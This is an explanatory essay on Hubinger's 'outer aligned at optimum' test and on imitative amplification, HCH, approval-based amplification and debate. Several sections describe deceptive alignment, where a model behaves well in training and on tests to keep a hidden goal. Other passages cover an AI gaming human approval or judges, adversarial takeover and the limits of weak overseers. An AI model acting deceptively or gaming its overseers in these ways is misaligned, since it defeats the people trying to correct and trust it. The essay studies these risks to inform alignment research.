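# Judging an AI alignment proposal by its limit: Hubinger's "Outer alignment and imitative amplification"

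## The 2020 post and the ideas it builds on

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that at least try to do what people want. Most proposed solutions are training methods, and in January 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to judge them in "Outer alignment and imitative amplification", a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the problem. He argued that for any training objective, we should ask what a model with a perfect score would be like, and whether every such model would at least be trying to do what we want. He thinks one method, imitative amplification, probably passes this test, because a model with a perfect score would answer exactly as an endless tree of humans consulting copies of themselves would. Nobody knows what a model with a perfect score would be like under the two rival methods he considers, approval-based amplification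 and debate.

Hubinger had recently joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, when he wrote the post; his résumé dates his research fellowship there from November 2019. He had come from an internship at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, the originator of amplification, and in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) said that the move reflected no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. The post reflects that background. In a July 2020 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he sided with what Christiano calls prosaic alignment, the approach of assuming that advanced AI will come from scaling up current machine learning and working out how to align it. Many of his colleagues at MIRI thought this approach was very unlikely to end well and were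 looking for another way to build AI. Hubinger continued with it, and in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared a much longer list of training recipes and referred readers to the January post for his definition of outer alignment.

### Loss functions and the two alignment problems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a model is the network with those numbers set to particular values. The loss function measures how badly a model does on the training examples, and the goal of training is to make the loss as low as possible. For each batch of examples, a procedure called gradient descent calculates a tiny change to the parameters that would lower the loss, then makes that change. Some methods instead maximize a reward, which is equivalent to minimizing a loss equal to the negative of the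 reward.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that separates the two problems. An agent learning to move through mazes gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and the doors in all the training mazes happen to be red.

A reward is outer aligned if we would want a model to satisfy it. A reward for finding doors is outer aligned if the designers wanted an agent that finds doors. If they wanted one that leads people out of a building, and some of the doors open onto cupboards, the reward is not outer aligned, because an agent that pursues it faithfully will lead people into cupboards.

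Inner alignment is about what the trained model pursues. Suppose the designers do want the agent to reach doors. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward gives gradient descent no basis for favoring an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may find the door, or it may get lost, which is an ordinary failure of skill. It may also navigate expertly to a red object. This last outcome worries Hubinger and his co-authors because the agent is still skilled in the new maze but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

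In the Future of Life Institute interview Hubinger blamed a habit of thought for hiding this possibility. People tend to say that a model is trying to minimise its loss, when all they know is that gradient descent selected it for doing well on the training examples. The loss function belongs to the training procedure and never enters the model. (Strictly, the 2019 paper reserves "inner alignment" for models that themselves run a search for whatever scores well on some internal objective. The looser sense will do here: whether the model pursues the training objective or some other one that also did well in training.)

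A model could also do well in training *because* it has some other goal. This is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with an agent that starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the first two are training. If the agent heads for B in either of those, training replaces its goal with A. An agent that knows this can reach B only once if it goes straight there, but three times if it goes to A in both training runs and so keeps its goal. It therefore achieves its own goal best by behaving during training exactly as an agent with the right goal would.

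"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for this to happen. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, have some grasp of the objective training is selecting it for, and expect the threat of correction to go away eventually. Testing is a weak defence because a model that can recognise a test can behave well during it.

### Humans consulting HCH

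The tree of humans in Hubinger's claim is Paul Christiano's idea. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first went online in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls the whole process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

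In a comment on the post, a reader sketched how this could work for a mathematical conjecture. Hugh thinks of lemmas that would settle it and asks the machine to prove them. As a small example, suppose the Hugh at the top is asked whether n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. He cannot see why it should be, but he knows that 30 is 2 × 3 × 5 and that a number divisible by each of these primes is divisible by 30. So he asks the machine separately whether n⁵ − n is always divisible by 2, by 3, and by 5.

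Each question goes to a separate copy of Hugh. The copy asked about 2 reasons without help that n⁵ and n are either both even or both odd, so their difference is even. The copy asked about 3 factors the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1) and notices that the first three factors are consecutive numbers, so one of them must be a multiple of 3. The copy asked about 5 finds the same factors but gets stuck, since three consecutive numbers need not include a multiple of 5. This copy splits the problem by the remainder when n is divided by 5 and asks his own machine about three cases: remainder 0, remainder 1 or 4, and remainder 2 or 3.

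That creates a third level with three more copies of Hugh, who can all answer directly. If the remainder is 0, n itself is a multiple of 5. If it is 1, n − 1 is a multiple of 5, and if it is 4, n + 1 is. If it is 2 or 3, n² + 1 is a multiple of 5, because 2² + 1 = 5 and 3² + 1 = 10. These cases cover every whole number, so the copy who was stuck on 5 can now report a proof. Hugh at the top combines it with the proofs for 2 and 3 and answers yes.

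This works only if Hugh makes some progress before he delegates. If he passed every question on unchanged, there would be an infinite tower of Hughs and nobody would do any work. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that where chains of questions never end, the definition does not pick out a single HCH, even for a given human, and that ruling out a bad solution would take separate work.

Nobody can run HCH, because the definition puts no limit on the depth of the tree and every person in it has to stay frozen until the copies below have finished. Even a tree of ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions, is far too big to run. Fully used, it contains about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh and some three million years of work. One commenter asked what such a tree could achieve. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version of the model could do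 something like get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to get fluent even in calculus.

People have nonetheless found two uses for the idea. Christiano presented it as a definition of a person's considered judgment. He wrote that, despite its problems, he knew no better way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". On this reading, HCH defines the answer Hugh would reach if he could think for as long as he liked, with as much help from copies of himself as he liked.

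The other use is as a training target that a real system could approach without ever reaching. Christiano had already listed versions that one could build. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the output that a human would rate highest after consulting that same algorithm. The first is close to what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, and the second to what he calls approval-based amplification.

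### What each scheme rewards

Hubinger's overview uses a notation for the two kinds of amplification. M is the model, H is the human, and Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M.

In one training step of imitative amplification, H receives a question, such as the one about n⁵ − n, puts sub-questions to M, reads the replies and writes an answer. M also answers the original question on its own. The loss is the distance between the two answers. For a language model, it usually depends on how much probability M gave to the sentences H wrote, and gradient descent adjusts M to raise that probability. H then has a slightly better M to consult on later questions, so the answers M has to imitate should improve too. Because M is trained to match what H would write with M's help, a neater proof than H's counts as a deviation, just as a worse one would.

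In approval-based amplification, M answers first. H then reviews and scores the answer, again with M to consult, and reinforcement learning adjusts M towards answers that score higher. H never has to write an answer. The neater proof now scores higher than H's own proof would have, provided H can see that it is better, but a faulty proof scores just as high if H mistakes it for a good one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate. Two models, or a model and a copy of itself, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole debate and picks the winner. The judge might be told to choose the agent that said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to increase its probability of winning.

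"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She would also lose by switching to Hawaii, because she had committed to Alaska and Bali was a good enough counterargument to it. After training, one can skip the argument and take the answer. A debater is not rewarded for matching what a human would have written, and the quality of its answer matters only as far as it helps the debater win before the judge.

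### Why study the loss function by itself

All three schemes are essentially choices of what to score. Whether the trained model is safe also depends on much else, including the network's architecture and the kinds of solution gradient descent tends to find. Hubinger looks at loss functions separately because they tend to outlast the rest.

Hubinger compares two deliberately silly plans, one to train image classification models and the other to train a straightforward convolutional network, once the standard design for recognising images. The first plan specifies an objective, and machine learning has become steadily better at it. The second specifies an architecture, and researchers soon replaced it with designs whose residual connections let signals skip over layers. An argument that a certain objective is safe therefore has some chance of applying to later designs, while an argument that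 depends on the details of one architecture will probably go out of date with it.

Hubinger concedes that progress can overtake work on objectives too, and that a good loss function is useless without some plan for inner alignment. For a particular training setup, a loss function can be called aligned if training with it in that setup produces aligned models. Without a specified setup, it is no longer obvious what "aligned" means for a loss function, so the post needs a definition that refers only to the models with the lowest possible loss.

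## What "outer aligned at optimum" means

Hubinger's definition treats a model purely as a function. Let X be the set of possible inputs and A the set of possible outputs, so that a model M assigns an output in A to each input in X. A loss function L gives every such model a number, and l* is the lowest number that any model gets:

l* = min L(M), over all functions M from X to A.

L is outer aligned at optimum if every model M* with L(M*) = l* is trying to do what we want.

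Several models can tie for the lowest loss, and if even one of them is trying to do something other than what we want, the loss function fails the test. The test doesn't cover models with a loss above l*, however badly they behave.

A stricter definition would require the loss to match our values for every model, from the most disastrous to the best. If U(M) is how good a model M is by our values, this means L = −aU + b for some constants a > 0 and b, so the loss falls in exact proportion as models get better. Hubinger thinks such a loss function is probably close to impossible to find. His own test only requires the models with the lowest loss to be good.

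### Why an optimum that nobody reaches might matter

Practical training never gets to l*, as Hubinger says himself. He cares about it because of Goodhart's law: a measure that has tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people push hard on the measure. A low loss may go with good behaviour in today's models and stop doing so when stronger models push it lower still. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, separates four ways in which this happens, with examples from basketball:

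- Regressional: a high score is partly the real thing and partly noise, so the top scorer is often not the best. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure does nothing for the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
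- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and breaks beyond it. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals games the measure. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Garrabrant's own AI example is adversarial: an AI that does what people want until it is strong enough to take over.

Hubinger argues that if all the models with the lowest loss are aligned, the link between loss and good behaviour holds even at the extreme, which almost entirely rules out causal and extremal failures. Regressional and adversarial failures cannot occur at the optimum but can still occur on the way there. The maze agent that seeks red things is a regressional failure, and deceptive alignment is an adversarial one.

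The claim about extremal failures looks too strong, because the test covers only the models at l*, not those between them and the models people have now. For example, suppose a firm trains a model to give the tax advice that a careful, honest accountant would give. For simplicity, there are only 100 questions the model will ever get, and the loss is the share of them on which its advice differs from the accountant's.

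- At a loss of 0.30, the model has learned the easy rules and declines to answer the other 30 questions. It isn't much use, but it is safe.
- At 0.10, it pursues the lowest possible tax bill. This agrees with the accountant on 90 questions, and on the other ten the model tells clients to hide income.
- At 0, it gives the accountant's advice on all 100 questions, so it never tells anyone to hide income.

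This loss function passes Hubinger's test. Yet the model became dangerous as the loss fell from 0.30 to 0.10, and the firm can't use the test to tell at what loss the danger begins or ends. The stricter definition would have excluded this case, because under L = −aU + b a lower loss always means a better model.

Hubinger would probably call the failure at 0.10 regressional, because the model has learned a stand-in for the right goal. One could equally call it extremal, because the loss tracked safety only within the range the firm had seen. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the four kinds often occur together. Hubinger calls passing the test "a very nice thing to have", but does not claim that it guarantees alignment.

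Alex Turner doubts that we need a loss function that is outer aligned at optimum. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping what goes on inside a model. It can do that even if it doesn't directly reflect what we want and wouldn't be safe for a smart agent to optimise.

### Three objections to the wording

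A commenter called Ofer argued that no loss function could meet the definition as written. For any model with the lowest possible loss, there could be a second model that is identical except that, when it starts running, it first hacks the operating system. Both formally give the same output for every input, so both have the lowest loss, but the second is plainly not aligned. The only exceptions Ofer allowed were loss functions that no model optimises and, in a later edit, perhaps ones that depend on more than the output.

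Hubinger's answer, in a reply to another reader's questions, was to count every channel between the model and the world as part of its input or output. Hacking the operating system is then an output, so the two models are different functions. This rescues the definition, but a loss that compares only the text of two answers would still fail, because it would give both models the same score. To pass, a loss must also penalise everything else the machine might do. Ofer's other example is a model that commits "mind crimes", meaning that it harms minds it simulates during its calculations. This is harder to deal with because the harm need not pass through any channel between the model and the world.

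The same reader asked whether a loss function should be called outer aligned with respect to some class of models. Hubinger agreed. He had used the class of all functions, which he called "obviously too large" but fully general. The choice of class can change whether a loss function is outer aligned. Suppose no network that the tax firm can build gets below a loss of 0.10. Then the model that tells clients to hide income is the best in its class, so the loss function is not outer aligned for the networks the firm can train, even though it is for the class of all functions.

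Another reader wondered why the definition includes the word "trying", since a literally optimal model would surely do what we want and never make even an honest mistake. Hubinger replied that HCH, the endless tree of humans, does make honest mistakes, and that he still wants to call it aligned. If the tree of Hughs gets a proof wrong, a perfect imitator makes the same mistake and incurs no loss.

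The drawback is that "trying", the word on which the definition's moral content depends, is the only one without a formal meaning. A function from inputs to outputs has no inner life in which to look for an intention, so whether it is "trying" has to be judged from its behaviour.

### Perfect training and infinite data

Hubinger partly does this in his November 2020 restatement, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. To decide whether an agent is intent aligned, one infers from its behaviour the objective it appears to pursue, then asks whether pursuing that objective without mistakes would lead to actions we would judge bad. One reviewer of the post complained that it is far from clear what it would mean to infer an objective perfectly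 from behaviour.

The phrase "infinite data" addresses a gap in the January definition, which did not specify which inputs to measure the loss on. If every door in the mazes is red, even a reward for reaching doors fails the test, because an agent that seeks red things ties for the best score with one that seeks doors, and only mazes with doors of another color, such as blue, can separate their scores.

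Hubinger's footnote explained infinite data as requiring optimal loss on every data point that the model "ever encounters". The researcher Richard Ngo objected that a model only ever encounters finitely many data points, so one that had memorised the right answer to each would qualify. He assumed that Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this condition was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. He only needed the model to give the best answer to every input it actually receives, in training or afterwards.

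Another commenter thought that this missed Ngo's point. Memorising a finite list is always one way to get a perfect score, and a list does not seem to be intent aligned. If it isn't, every objective has an optimal model that isn't intent aligned, so no objective is outer aligned. Hubinger could reply that a list does no harm if it gives a good answer every time anyone asks. But the list might contain anything under the questions nobody asks, so this reply would make "trying to do what we want" mean little more than never actually having done otherwise.

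Deception raised the question of where the data comes from. Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that a badly behaved model has only two possible explanations. If the model was optimal in training, the training objective is at fault because it gave a bad model the best score. If it was not optimal, the search failed to find the best-scoring model. A deceptive model can be optimal in training, so on Wentworth's account, deception that survives perfect training is an outer alignment failure.

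Wentworth uses evolution as an analogy. A desire for birth control did not reduce the number of offspring our ancestors had, because birth control was not available to them, so even a perfect search for fitness in their environment could have produced that desire. Masturbation was available and presumably wasted some effort, so he attributes it to an imperfect search.

Hubinger drew the opposite conclusion because the infinite data in his limit also includes everything the model encounters after training. A deceptive model has to defect somewhere in that data, which makes its loss worse than optimal. The deceptive agent in the three-by-three grid, for example, scores perfectly over its two training runs but poorly over all five. Deception therefore never appears in Hubinger's limit, and he always classes it as an inner alignment failure.

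A participant in the discussion replied that infinite data can come in any mixture, with perhaps 25% from training or 98%, and that a model optimising an average will accept errors on rare inputs to do better on common ones. Hubinger thought this did not matter for supervised learning, where the model learns from labelled answers, because a perfect model has to be optimal on every data point, however rare. For reinforcement learning, he proposed using the situations the agent faces once deployed.

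The participant's counterexample was a model that diagnoses cancer from MRI scans. With infinite data, the same image would appear many times, sometimes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without, so no model could be right every time. The best answer depends on the proportions. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospitals, but only 40% do in the hospitals that later use the model. The best yes-or-no answer then differs between the two groups of hospitals. Imitating a person has the same problem if the person would answer the same question differently on different days.

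Hubinger said he wanted a definition that eliminates problems of generalising from training to new situations. Wentworth wanted one that separates those problems out without assuming them away. In a later update to his post, Wentworth accepted that Hubinger's division was reasonable but said its names were misleading. He restated his argument to fit that division, saying that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together give an aligned system. Much of the quarrel was therefore over words, but a proof about Hubinger's limit assumes good performance after deployment, which is where a deceptive model would differ from an honest one.

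How the data is defined can also change whether a whole class of proposals is judged outer aligned. In his overview, Hubinger judged that some prediction-based schemes are probably not outer aligned. He took perfect prediction to require the universal prior, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and favours simpler ones. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict well for a while in order to gain influence over later predictions.

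*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* uses Hubinger's own footnote to argue against this. Imitating a human is a form of prediction, so the argument would count against imitative amplification too. And if optimal means giving the best answer on every data point the model ever receives, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot manipulate anyone, because changing an answer would make it wrong. An exception is predictions that influence what they predict, where several different answers might each come true.

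The post also shows that the meaning of "optimal" is clearer for some training tasks than for others. In chess, a program can check who won, and for imitation, one can ask what the person would have said. But for a model trained on a large amount of internet text, one has to imagine a process that would have produced far more text than exists, and the optimal model depends on which process one chooses. Hubinger conceded that reinforcement learning has a similar limit. A reward function may have no clear meaning over the whole world, and in that case "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept".

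### Sorting failures by their cause

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment: three framings*, offers a way to distinguish outer from inner misalignment without referring to an ideal optimum. He considers a model that behaves competently but badly in a new setting. On the simplest account, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score the bad behaviour highly, and inner if it would score it low. This works when the new setting resembles the old one. When it doesn't, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to the new setting, and whether the failure counts as outer or inner depends on which extension we choose.

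So Ngo asks what caused the misbehaviour. A failure is outer if the main cause was wrong rewards in training, and inner if it was the model's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others. To make this more exact, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Suppose the tax model tells clients to hide income. The failure is outer if the model does this because three of its training answers did, and correcting them would have prevented it. The failure is inner if all the answers were right and the model would have learned to pursue low tax bills under almost any change to the rewards.

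The distinction becomes a matter of degree, and it shifts as people get better at assigning rewards. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to reward a network for its internal workings as well as its behavior. If they work, some failures now classed as inner would be classed as outer, which he counts as progress because outer failures are easier to see and fix. He also puts models that tamper with their own reward in a separate category, whereas Hubinger counts the ways a loss function can be hacked as part of the loss function.

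Ngo's version applies to systems that exist, including ones that keep learning after release. For those, he asks whether better feedback could have changed the model's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. But his version is mainly a tool for diagnosis, so it needs a real or imagined failure. With Hubinger's test, people can in principle approve or reject a loss function before training a model with it, provided they can work out what the optimal models are.

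## The argument for imitating humans rather than seeking their approval

Hubinger's case for imitative amplification has three premises:

1. The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH.
2. HCH is aligned, at least if the humans in it follow careful instructions.
3. Nobody knows what the optimum of approval-based amplification or of debate is like.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, imitative amplification is outer aligned at optimum. Premise 3 implies only that nobody can currently show that approval and debate pass this test, not that they fail it. Hubinger therefore concludes that imitation has a stronger claim to outer alignment than either of them.

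### Premise 1: the optimum is HCH

For a question q, let M(q) be the model's own answer and Amp(M)(q) the answer Hugh writes after consulting the model. The loss on q is the distance between them. Suppose for now that Hugh always answers the same way in the same circumstances. A distance can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two answers match, so a model has zero loss on every question exactly when

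M(q) = Amp(M)(q) for every q.

Such a model is called a fixed point of Amp, because Hugh gives the same answers when consulting it as it gives alone. HCH is a fixed point by definition, since it answers as Hugh would if he could consult it. It therefore has the lowest possible loss.

The premise also requires HCH to be the only fixed point. In the tree for whether n⁵ − n is always divisible by 30, the copies of Hugh at the bottom answered without consulting anyone. M can't affect their answers, so it has to match them. The copy asked about divisibility by 5 consults M only on those bottom questions, so he gets the same replies and writes the same answer as he would in HCH, and M has to match that too. Repeating this step up the tree determines M's answer to the original question. The same reasoning works for any question whose sub-questions run out after finitely many levels.

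The argument also requires zero loss on the sub-questions. Suppose training never included the case where n leaves remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 5, and M wrongly replies that n² + 1 is not a multiple of 5 there. The copy working on 5 then reports that the claim is false, and Hugh at the top answers no. If M also answers no, it has zero loss on the question it was trained on but is still wrong. Hubinger therefore requires the training data to keep growing during training. He admits that finite datasets give no good guarantee and leaves that problem to inner alignment. In his overview, he describes the limit as infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinitely long training.

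Christiano conceded that there can be many fixed points when questions don't run out. A commenter on his post, cousin_it, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A model that always gave this answer would match Hugh perfectly. Christiano said he wouldn't count on a training method to avoid such solutions.

In the extreme case, Hugh passes every question to the model M unchanged and repeats its reply. Then Amp(M)(q) = M(q) for every M, so every model has zero loss. A model that always tells the truth, one that answers "7" to everything, and one that advises people to eat poison are all equally optimal. Hubinger's test requires every optimal model to be trying to do what we want, so imitating this Hugh fails it.

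It is safer if Hugh does some of the work himself. If he answers even one question without consulting the machine, a model that gives the universal answer to everything has nonzero loss on that question. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh could pass along a count of how many times a question has been subdivided. If the count has a maximum, and anyone who receives a question at that maximum must answer alone, every chain ends and there is only one fixed point. But that fixed point is a finite tree, which might be less capable than the endless one.

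If Hugh's answers vary from day to day, even a perfect imitator has some loss, because it can only match how often he gives each answer. A model could reduce this loss by making Hugh more predictable. Hubinger notes in a footnote that a model that chooses its answers for their consequences might therefore make them simpler, and so less useful. He prefers a "myopic" model, which compares each answer with a fixed standard and ignores the answer's effects. The derivation of HCH likewise requires training to treat Hugh's answer as a fixed target that M cannot influence.

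### Premise 2: HCH is aligned

Hubinger trusts HCH because it "is just a bunch of humans after all", and because we can instruct them not to, for example, "instantiate arbitrary Turing machines". A Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. If each copy of Hugh carried out one step of a program without understanding it, the tree could run a dangerous program even if everyone in it meant well. Hubinger calls the question of whether HCH is aligned "pretty complicated" and asks readers who strongly disagree with him to assume that it is aligned for the sake of the post.

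One reader replied that human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, a post about making groups of copies harder to corrupt, Christiano describes two ways this could happen. Certain ideas might spread through the tree because the copies tend to repeat them, whether or not they are true or useful. Or the copies might produce a dangerous plan through steps that each look innocent. Suppose Hugh asks one copy what the user wants, then gives the answer to a second copy and asks which action would best satisfy those wants. The second copy then searches for the action that scores highest on a rough description of someone's values, so Goodhart's law applies again.

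Christiano thinks that the spread of bad ideas is probably solvable. The innocent-looking steps worry him more, because being sensible isn't enough to avoid them. Hugh would have to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and researchers don't yet understand this well. In the overview, Hubinger argues that since we control what the humans do, we should be able to ensure that all the optimization comes from them and not from ideas competing to spread. He grants that the humans might still carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. This is more cautious than "just a bunch of humans", because it makes alignment depend on who the humans are and what they have agreed to do.

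Another objection is that one corrupted copy could mislead the rest. Christiano distinguishes this problem from random failure. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of turning destructive, several copies can check each other's work, since they are unlikely to fail together. But if a clever argument would persuade Hugh to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. Christiano calls such an input an attack. It could arrive with the original question, or one copy could think of it and pass it on.

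His remedy is to limit what each copy can read. A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who can read whatever arrives, for between 15 minutes and a day. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only messages from a set small enough to check for attacks. Christiano would feel fairly safe with 10⁸ possible messages and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of seven or eight words. Larger questions have to be split up so that nobody sees the whole.

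This makes the tree lose some human abilities. Someone who knows French can read a sentence and translate it but may be unable to explain how, so the work can't be divided among people who each see two words. Christiano accepts that after enough splitting, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. Because the set of messages is finite, one could also replace Hugh with a table of his responses. The fact that the tree consists of people is then a weaker reason to trust it, because it no longer uses most of what makes Hugh's judgment human.

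When a reader asked Hubinger which kind of overseer he had in mind, he answered that high bandwidth is generally necessary and that he doubted low bandwidth could do very much. High bandwidth keeps the overseers recognizably human, but it also leaves them open to the attacks Christiano wanted to exclude.

In the same exchange, Hubinger said that a ban on running arbitrary Turing machines might make HCH less competitive but not less aligned. The reader replied that strict enough instructions make HCH trivially aligned, since everyone in the tree could be told to answer nothing but simple arithmetic. A claim that HCH is aligned therefore needs to specify how capable it is. Hubinger called this a good point and said he thinks HCH with actual people and careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for particular people rather than at a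 particular level of capability, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level would require.

I think the reader's point does real damage.

Premise 2 becomes an uncertain claim about particular people and instructions, and nobody would have a reason to build an HCH that is safe because it does very little. The argument therefore depends heavily on Hubinger's case that imitation can be competitive.

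### Whether imitation can compete

Hubinger's first reply to worries about competitiveness is that nobody should build an unsafe system just because a safe one is weaker. He makes an exception, as a last resort, for a race against a team whose AI would probably be less safe. Even then, he thinks a safe method could need a constant factor more resources and still be competitive enough.

He also expects the drawbacks of imitation to be manageable. Imitative amplification is a language modeling problem, so general progress in language modeling should carry over to it. He thinks language, including embedded images and video, is rich enough for the tasks that matter most at first, such as helping to design the next AI system. Training on language probably wouldn't teach fine motor control, but he doubts that the first advanced systems will need it.

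Critics of imitation say that it wastes effort by treating every example as equally important. Hubinger answers that training can select the most useful examples or give them more weight in the loss. This does not change the optimum, because if every weight is positive, the weighted total is zero only when the loss on each example is zero.

The overview separates two questions that the January post treated as one. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. For imitative amplification, Hubinger says performance competitiveness depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of humans can reproduce, the method falls short on them. Whether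 a real model is large enough to imitate such a tree is a separate problem.

### Premise 3: the optimum of approval-based amplification

Hubinger points out that the optimum of approval-based amplification isn't the answer that HCH would rate highest, because the person giving the rating also consults a model trained on approval.

Suppose Hugh has to score a proof that the model submits. He is unsure whether one step is valid, so he asks his machine. In HCH, the machine would reply with what another Hugh would write. A machine that maximizes approval instead gives whatever reply would score highest with another Hugh, who has the same kind of machine to help him. This makes a tree in which people alternate with approval-maximizers, each looking for the answer that will score highest with the part of the tree below it. If some worthless reply would impress Hugh more than any honest one, a perfect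 maximizer will find it, and this can happen at every level.

Hubinger thinks it extremely likely that models can game human approval, since people already do so all the time. The evidence from AI systems is less direct. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines nested oversight, in which weaker trusted models check stronger ones over one or more levels. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, which uses the same rating scale, a player with a 400-point advantage expects to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. This supports the worry that a weaker checker will often miss what a stronger system is doing. But the overseers are models, and the success rate doesn't measure how often a person approves a bad answer.

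Hugh could turn approval back into imitation by writing his own answer first, then scoring the model's answer by how close it is to his. If he did this faithfully, the optimum would be HCH. Hubinger is skeptical because Hugh still has to read the model's answer, and reading it could change how he thinks about the scoring.

People keep considering approval because recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one. An approval-maximizer might therefore find proofs that no human in HCH would think of, but it might also find ideas that only sound good. Hubinger notes that if the faults in those ideas take a long time to appear, the method will look more competitive than it is.

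### Saunders: humans can search for approval too

William Saunders disputed the contrast between imitation and approval, arguing in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) that with unlimited computation the two produce the same result. Suppose Hugh is asked for a proof. He generates candidate texts, has the machine rate each one, and submits the one with the highest rating instead of trying to write a proof himself. A model that imitates him perfectly will output the highest-rated text, just as a model trained on approval would.

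The researchers Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that this isn't really imitation. Shah described it as reinforcement learning by random search. He said imitation would mean running the amplified system on many questions, recording its answers, and training the model to reproduce them. Dai added that if the overseer searches only a little, for safety, the model should do the same. In the January post, Hubinger agreed with them and classed both of Saunders's schemes as approval-based.

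Saunders replied that he was imitating a human who may do anything, including run this search, so the system can run it too unless somebody forbids it. Forbidding it requires working out what a safe, limited search looks like, and may remove much of the system's ability. When Dai asked whether long training would eventually find an answer that exploits the overseer, Saunders agreed and said that the problem affects both methods. He hoped, among other things, that the overseer could use more computation on each new candidate, so that it never accepts a bad one.

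His objection is compatible with premise 1, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend. The optimum is still a tree of humans, but we can't tell from that what the humans are doing. In a comment on the January post, Saunders said that imitation seemed safer overall and that he would use it wherever possible, but he feared that many problems would need approval-maximizing search anyway, such as finding better ways to divide up a task than people now use. He also pointed out that one can restrict the other methods, for example by allowing debaters to use only direct quotations from a human-written text. The remaining difference is that approval-based training always includes the search, while imitation includes it only if the humans choose to run it.

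### Premise 3: the optimum of debate

Debate is supposed to make approval harder to game, because each debater gains by exposing the other's tricks. Hubinger doubts that this is enough, because a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one if it has fewer points to attack or more rhetorical force. His more basic objection is that nobody knows what optimal play looks like. Finding out would require understanding superhuman play in a game where a human judges arbitrary strings of text.

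In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman argues that the best strategy is usually to fill an answer with the most valuable information available, because its length is limited. That information rarely has anything to do with the question. In his example, the debaters are asked "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question and describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, with a convincing argument that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. Collman argues that a judge who cares about consequences will choose Bob.

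A commenter objected that the judge can read both answers and use Bob's information while still declaring Alice the winner. Collman replied that the verdict also trains the debaters. He compared the situation to a debate about when to have lunch in a burning building. If one debater mentions the fire and the other says one o'clock, the judge will want to encourage more warnings like the one about the fire.

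Collman considered whether the judge could follow the rules and ask for the valuable information later. He thought a strong debater could argue that waiting would do too much harm, or could offer an improvement to the debate rules themselves. Choosing a judge who is strict about the rules might not help, because a capable enough debater could talk the judge out of following them. Restricting debates to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions would mostly solve the problem in practice, but would make the system much less useful.

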